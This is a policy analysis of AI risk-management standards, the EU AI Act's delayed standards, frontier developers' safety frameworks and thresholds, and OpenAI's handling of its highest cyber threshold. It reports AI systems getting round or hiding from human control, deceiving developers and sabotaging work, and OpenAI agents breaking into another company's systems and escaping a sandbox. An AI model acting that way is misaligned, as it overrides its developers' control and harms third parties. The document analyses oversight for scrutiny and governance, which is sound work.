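The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "generic voluntary guidance". The framework divides risk management into four functions. A company governs by setting policies and assigning responsibilities, maps the risks of a system in its context, measures how trustworthy the system is, and manages the risks by deciding which to avoid, reduce or accept. A company could apply all four functions to a filter against weapons advice without learning from the framework how many dangerous requests the filter is allowed to let through.

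NIST's one firm piece of advice is that if a system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". This could have more force in California than NIST intended, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that promised to follow the NIST document in full might have to stop when that advice applied, but it would still judge whether a risk was catastrophic.

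Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the NIST framework for developers of the most capable models. They advise developers to set limits on unacceptable risk, check them before each major step in development or release, and keep track of serious risks that nobody can measure yet. They suggest controls such as independent audits, staged release and scaling models up gradually. Their guidance is more specific than the NIST framework, but developers apply the controls "as appropriate", and the list of priority steps does not match any control to a level of capability.

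The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, helps a company set up a management system for AI. A company that follows it has a process for choosing safeguards, but the safeguards it chooses may still be weak. The European Commission did not consider ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient even as a management standard for the AI Act, because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. A comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, also shows that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 covers the compliance strategy required by Article 17 of the Act.

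Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are therefore writing new standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission has asked them to cover ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. All ten concern "high-risk AI systems", which the Act defines mainly by their use. For example, software that screens job applicants is high-risk even if it could not help anyone make a weapon.

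The committee's first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it too consists of management steps. The standards on robustness and cybersecurity may be more technical, but they will cover systems like the recruitment tool, not the general-purpose model it may be built on.

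Article 40 of the Act allows for standards on general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission does not appear to have requested any, and as far as the public record shows, nobody has started to write one, so the code serves in place of a standard.

A standard would protect a company more than the code does, because the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. This protection would also make an outdated standard more harmful than an outdated code. Suppose a standard published in 2028 specified a type of filter, and by 2029 attackers had learned to get past it. A company that still used the filter could claim the presumption until the Commission withdrew the standard's legal status. A signatory to the code has no such presumption, so the AI Office could challenge the filter immediately.

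### What happened when the EU waited for standards

The AI Act's timetable for high-risk systems relied on standards being ready in time. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the rules for these systems were due to apply two or three years after the Act was adopted in 2024. The rules did not depend legally on standards, but without them each company would have had to work out for itself what adequate human oversight or robustness meant.

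By October 2025 the drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, in which national members and others comment on it, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Even with these measures, they aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, after the first duties were due to begin in August.

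The EU then moved the deadlines through a July 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also removed the power to approve codes.

| High-risk systems | Original deadline | New deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

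According to recital 40, the date was moved because standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The fallback, "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing, was also late. The recital adds that keeping the original date would have jeopardised the rules' effective application and risked a significant rise in costs.

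The Commission had proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the new deadlines as the latest possible dates. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, since the dates no longer depend on when standards appear. But the 2024 Act also set fixed dates, and the legislators postponed them.

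The delay will also have effects after 2027. Under recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from most of the rules for years.

EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, about ten weeks after the original deadline for the first group of systems. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes. The standard covers only one of the ten areas.

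The rules on general-purpose models kept to their timetable. The duties began in August 2025 and the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect a year later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. This is some evidence in favour of codes, since providers had one to follow, though it arrived only weeks before the duties began. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the AI Office supervises these models centrally, while the high-risk rules needed new authorities in every member state.

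A similar delay would probably be more harmful for frontier models. A recruitment tool may treat applicants unfairly during the extra 16 months, which is a real harm, but it will still be much the same kind of tool afterward. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time, and the last might have dangerous abilities that the first lacked.

### How fast the rules and the models change

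One common measure of AI progress is the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. The tasks are mostly in software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in May 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months, and Anthropic gave a similar figure in June.

If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. From one-hour tasks today, models would progress to eight-hour tasks in a year and 64-hour tasks, or eight working days, in two years.

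Other evidence suggests a slower rate. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, an increase of at least threefold. The table uses both rates to show how much task length would grow during each process.

| Process | Time | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if task length triples every year |
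|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the EU code | 11 months | About 7 times | About 3 times |
| Yearly review of a developer's framework | 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| A code revised every two years (illustrative) | 24 months | 64 times | 9 times |
| The first harmonised standard, from request to legal effect | About 41 months | About 1,200 times | About 43 times |

The two-year interval is only an illustration, because Article 56 of the AI Act doesn't set one. It requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes "as appropriate". Developers can change their frameworks faster than anyone can change a code or a standard, because they are free to revise a framework between yearly reviews, such as the week after a worrying test.

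The 41 months run from May 2023, when the European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, to October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* dates the request to 2021, which would make the process longer. Part of the delay was unusual, because the AI Act was only a proposal in 2023 and the Commission later had to revise its request to match the final law. If the count starts when the Act entered into force in August 2024, the standard took about 26 months.

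If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the process also took 41 months, the standard would gain legal effect in June 2030. JTC 21 could work faster by starting from the text of the code. But EN 18286 took roughly a year to get from the public enquiry to legal effect, so even a complete draft would not quickly become a harmonised standard.

A small drafting group can agree on a text sooner than a full committee, but fewer people can see which options it rejected and why. CEN and CENELEC say that the working groups and the public can still comment on each draft. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

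### Why longer tasks do not mean proportionate danger

A model that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous, partly because some dangerous help is brief. A novice trying to grow a pathogen might need only a five-minute answer about why the last attempt failed, which a model could give even if it couldn't work on its own for an hour. A model might also complete week-long programming projects and still be little use in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "jagged" because systems that excel at some difficult tasks fail at simpler ones.

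The danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well defenders are prepared. If software companies use the same model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers exploit them, a large gain in cyber ability could do less damage than a small gain that only attackers have.

The trend may not last, either. Bengio and colleagues say progress to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The 41-month row is especially uncertain because it assumes more than ten consecutive doublings.

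Even so, the comparison helps in deciding what to put in each document. Encryption suits a standard because it protects weak and strong models alike. It is riskier for a standard to specify how closely a company should monitor a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because the right level of monitoring depends on what the model can do, which may change several times before the standard takes effect.

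### Clauses that need no redrafting

Defenders of the current laws can reply that the comparison is unfair, because the duties to use state-of-the-art methods and appropriate safeguards keep up with the technology without redrafting. The European Commission takes a similar approach to standards. In its request to CEN and CENELEC, it describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", meaning they should prescribe results rather than techniques. Such a standard could outlast several generations of models.

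The Commission can also add detail to a code without revising it. Its October 2026 study of who inside a company should be responsible for risk interprets the code's existing text, so signatories did not have to agree to a new one. This is quicker than a full revision, though the study came out more than 15 months after the final code.

This is a good reply to the charge that the rules will soon be obsolete, but the experience with high-risk systems shows its limits. The rules for those systems also contain a clause whose requirements change as the technology develops. As the Commission notes in its request, companies must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they meet the rules. That clause was already in the Act in 2024. Yet when the detailed standards were late, the legislators postponed the duties instead of telling companies to rely on the state of the art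 until the standards arrived.

Providers of frontier models may need less help than a small firm that sells recruitment software, because they employ many of the researchers who develop new safeguards. Still, an updating clause can change their obligations immediately without shortening the time they need to build a safeguard. If a monitoring system takes a year to build and test, the provider must start a year before it needs the system, when the state of the art may not yet include anything similar.

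A rule could deal with this by adding an earlier threshold at which work on the safeguard must begin. Suppose testers agree that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and the monitoring system takes 12 months to build. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that time, so the company must start work when its model can do five-hour tasks. If the length only triples each year, the company can wait until the model can do tasks of about 13 hours.

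A company that underestimated the rate might wait for 13-hour tasks. If task length then doubled every four months, it would reach the dangerous level in a little over six months, and the company's monitoring system would be almost six months late. A cautious rule would therefore use the faster estimate, even though the company might then spend money on a safeguard long before needing it.

This calculation works only if task length tracks the danger in question, which is more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons. It also needs an estimate of how long the safeguard will take to build. Neither the EU code nor the state laws expressly require such an estimate or set a date by which work on the safeguard must begin.

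## What do developers' frameworks say about thresholds not yet reached?

No law prevents a developer from putting the missing estimate and start date in its own framework, and the developer knows better than anyone how long its safeguards take to build. But the frameworks leading companies had published by 2025 were least detailed about their highest thresholds, where a late start could do the most damage.

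### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but not kept it.

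The researchers, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area and whether it commits to halting development if it cannot meet its own standard for safeguards. Scores run from 0 per cent, for a framework that does not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, for one that meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

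The criteria fall into four groups, each of which counts for a quarter of the total.

| Group | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
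| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20 per cent.

Low scores alone are weak evidence, because the criteria compare a new industry with ones that have managed risks for decades. The gap between 18 and 54 per cent is better evidence, because a company could close it by adopting only commitments that other AI companies have already made. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy practices like internal audits from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

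The ranking is less reliable. The scores depend on what companies write, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the ratings site AI Lab Watch, which covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

### Where the detail runs out

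Several companies described their safeguards in detail for lower thresholds but not for higher ones. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It listed specific measures for ASL-2, described ASL-3 mostly by outcomes such as "defense in depth", and set no standard for ASL-4. OpenAI specified the security it required for models with "High" capability but not for those with "Critical" capability. G42 defined its safeguards against misuse for three of its four levels.

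No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed. Some scored much higher on security, including Amazon, which named particular encryption standards, gave nearly three pages of detail and scored 74 per cent for its measures against theft. Safeguards against losing control of a model were the weakest, with a median score of 6 per cent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

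Companies can describe safeguards in detail before they need them, at least for the next threshold. Anthropic's public log of changes to its framework includes a plan from October 2024 for safeguards that none of its models yet needed (Anthropic, 2026). The plan had four layers: restrictions on access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for anything the filters miss, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic called the plan non-binding, but its current policy commits it to maintaining filters, access controls and similar protections. It could describe these safeguards in 2024 partly because its teams were already building them, which they could not have done for a danger that nobody yet understood.

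A framework can also set a warning level below the threshold itself. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a model framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that does this. Its "red line" marks unacceptable risk. When a model approaches the lower "yellow line", the developer should add protection and oversight before going further. The yellow line could also serve as the deadline for starting work on a safeguard, if the developer set it far enough below the red line.

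### Two companies' highest thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, most risks had only one level. The exception, with two, was "instrumental reasoning", which here means working out how to get round human control in pursuit of a goal. At the second, higher level, a model could do this in ways its developer could no longer monitor.

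Measuring that would be difficult, because a model that can hide its reasoning could presumably do so during a test. Google DeepMind described its levels for this kind of risk as "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and for that reason set no criteria for accepting the risk. So if a model reached the second level, the framework would not determine whether the company had to stop.

Anthropic's highest threshold is easier to measure, although the company has had trouble defining it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is met in either of two cases:

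1. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

Progress that is twice as fast means two years' progress in one year. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double speed, the yearly gain would be nine times nine, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

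Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold meant twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In July it excluded the case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months.

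### How Anthropic reached its threshold

Anthropic judged in its August risk report that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

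METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, but a threshold of two falls well inside the interval, so even a long investigation with confidential data could not establish from these figures alone whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it had, in a comment quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

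In the end, Anthropic relied on a forecast. On 10 November 2026, it said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

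Allowing a forecast to trigger the threshold improves readiness, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects, and the company had METR leave some of its forecasts out of the published assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

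### What the companies plan to do at these thresholds

| Company | Planned response | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It is "actively researching approaches to addressing models" at its second level of instrumental reasoning | A promise to decide later |
| Anthropic | "Moonshot" research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers | A promise to look for a safeguard |
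| Anthropic | "Eyes on everything": logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats from staff and from AI | A named measure, with no standard for how much it must catch |
| Anthropic | Systematic assessments of its models' behaviour and tendencies, including attempts to fool its own auditing methods | A named measure, with no pass mark |
| Anthropic | Internal testing that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them | An outcome that it can test |
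| Anthropic | Published risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer | A duty to disclose |

Google DeepMind was more specific about preventing theft. For models that could help an attacker build even more powerful ones, it recommended "substantially strengthened security" and referred to levels on RAND's scale. An outside expert could check whether the company had reached such a level, but the recommendation does not oblige the company to reach it.

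Anthropic's goal on jailbreaks is the best example of planning in either framework. In February 2026 the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 and a way to judge success, and said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, about five weeks before it declared that it had met the threshold. The company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September.

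So at least one part of the plan was ready in time, but it finds weaknesses in filters without fixing them, and the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons. The moonshot projects, which Anthropic had launched by April, are research and may produce nothing usable. After the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Anthropic sets a much higher standard in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by leading states, could use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security at around SL4 on RAND's scale, one level above the minimum that the EU code's drafters removed. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

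### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was firmer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with public goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the industry.

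Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also concluded that a fixed list of safeguards for future models was "overly rigid", and that developers should instead have to argue convincingly that their systems were safe.

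The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This seems a fair complaint even if Anthropic's reasoning is sound. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and the risk of falling behind competitors was already obvious when Anthropic made the promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

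The old policy also had a serious weakness, because it required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate but never settled what would be adequate at the highest levels. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. The new policy gives more detail about what the company will do at its highest threshold, but much less about what happens if it fails to do it. Under the old pledge, the company would have had to decide in November 2026 whether its safeguards were good enough to continue, whereas it now has to report on them and explain why the benefits justify the risks.

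Anthropic can still pause, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Some later changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's board, has been able to request an external review of any risk report.

The timing of a change to a framework can matter as much as its content. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before its new policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed an earlier R&D threshold. This does not show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid the consequences of crossing that threshold, since a rewrite of this size must have taken longer than two weeks. xAI's case looks worse. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded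 in cyber tests. xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, did not include those thresholds.

### How the law treats a weaker framework

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, before Anthropic dropped its pledge. But the law may not make the Responsible Scaling Policy binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and it says in the current policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance framework.

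If the compliance document alone is Anthropic's legal framework, California's Attorney General can enforce only the promises in it. Anthropic could then weaken its better-known policy without changing its obligations under the main provision of SB 53, as long as it did not mislead anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company has good reason to keep the two documents separate, because it can set ambitious goals in the voluntary one without risking a penalty whenever it falls short. But readers may mistake the voluntary document for the binding one.

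Even if SB 53 covers the Responsible Scaling Policy, the February change was probably lawful. Anthropic published the new version with its reasons, and the law does not set a standard for how good those reasons must be.

The EU code is stricter. Anthropic has signed it, so even after deleting its voluntary pledge to pause, it may proceed only if it has found a model's risks acceptable. The AI Office could therefore ask how Anthropic would decide to stop under the new policy, and challenge an answer that depended too heavily on what its competitors were doing.

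### When competitors have weaker safeguards

Anthropic's earlier policy already contained a marginal-risk clause. If another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Under Meta's framework, a model met the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which would exclude a model if competing models could do the same harm.

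Anthropic's current policy makes its promises to delay depend on competitors from the start:

- If Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses the R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
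- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises cover cases where a delay would harm Anthropic least. They do not cover a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. To apply them, Anthropic also needs information about competitors' unreleased models, and it concedes that it will often not have enough.

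The best argument for such clauses is that a careful developer that pauses alone may lose money and influence without protecting anyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a safety-minded company can also move others towards better practices, and can do so more effectively when it is in the lead.

However, individually correct arguments can together lead to a bad result. Suppose companies A and B both have models that could help with a biological weapon, and good filters. A removes its filter to save money. B can now truthfully argue that removing its own would add little risk, because attackers can already use A's model. Once B removes its filter, A can truthfully argue that restoring its own would be pointless, because attackers would switch to B's model. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening of safeguards.

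The argument also fits some dangers better than others. With misuse, a second unprotected model may add little because an attacker needs only one. But each new model that might escape control adds its own chance of disaster. If two companies each run a separate 1 per cent risk, the combined risk is about 2 per cent, so the first company's recklessness does not excuse the second's. This matters for Anthropic's R&D threshold because one of the main concerns there is that AI systems inside a company could sabotage its work.

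Anthropic has some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If it relies partly on that argument to justify continuing while the overall danger is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' in its risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These steps make the reasoning visible, but every final decision remains inside the company.

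Anthropic concedes in its policy that it would probably be better for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If such limits applied to every leading developer, none could cite a less careful competitor as a reason to go faster.

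## What happened when a model reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold?

OpenAI had a blunter rule for its highest thresholds than Anthropic did. It would halt further development if a model reached one before it had specified suitable safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks, and two days later it began a limited release of the model as GPT-6 Astra. By then SB 53 had been in force for eight months, and the AI Office had been able to enforce the EU's rules for a month.

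### What OpenAI had written in advance

The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each subject has two thresholds, High and Critical. These are the entries for cyberattacks:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
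| Safeguards against misuse | Required before release, with examples | No standard |
| Safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes | Required before large-scale use inside the company, with examples | No standard |
| Security | A list of required practices, such as multi-factor authentication | No standard |
| If the safeguards are missing | No release until OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised the risk | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards |

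The fairly detailed examples of safeguards for High include training the model to refuse, checking users' identities, and having a second AI system supervise the model. OpenAI presented them as illustrations, not a checklist. It also committed to choosing how to measure each safeguard it used and what level the safeguard must reach, but the framework does not contain any of those levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) nevertheless promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice.

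For the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards, rather than setting out the safeguards itself. Read alone, this rule would let OpenAI resume training as soon as it had specified the safeguards, even if it hadn't built them. Another passage closes most of that gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is still in development.

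OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would start working on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High threshold came first, and OpenAI had partly prepared for it, planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes a coding model that was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. In one test, it completed 80 per cent of the simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for the previous coding model. These results did not prove that the model had reached High, but OpenAI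 could not rule it out and treated the model as High. OpenAI had spent months building safeguards against misuse, and they were in place at launch.

The dispute was about the other kind of safeguard, against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken both its own framework and SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said its framework requires these safeguards for a model with High cyber capability only if the model can also operate independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the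 system card.

The framework's text favors the Midas Project's side of this argument. The column of required safeguards calls for protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company, and it doesn't limit this requirement to autonomous models. The words about long-range autonomy appear in the next column, which describes the risk. An appendix also lists a lack of autonomy as one argument OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. OpenAI would have little reason to include this argument if models without autonomy didn't need those safeguards.

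On either reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, and Nolan notes that the company admitted it had no definitive test. OpenAI also reported in the system card that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A model can improve and still fall short of a threshold, but without a definitive test, nobody outside the company could tell whether this model fell short.

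A representative of California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own plan and mainly requires it to follow the plan and be honest about it. But a plan with an ambiguous sentence is hard to enforce, and in this case OpenAI both wrote the sentence and published the clarification on the day it needed one.

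It is also unclear how far the framework is legally binding. It targets harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, far above SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. Five months later, Nolan (2026) called the framework a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*. Both descriptions could be right, since OpenAI adopted the framework before SB 53 existed and may since have relied on it to comply with the law.

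### From a warning to a release in four weeks

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which prompted OpenAI to revise its approach. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

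Several safety experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have reached Critical already. Johnston thought so on a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the definition.

Astra was a separate model, and OpenAI says it was not involved. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical, its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations.

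| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Explained the slowdown, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
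| 3 September | Began a limited release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the decision of 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from newer flaws. Astra did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

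The entry for Critical had listed no safeguards for almost 16 months when OpenAI gave its warning. Less than four weeks later, the company had safeguards it considered good enough for release.

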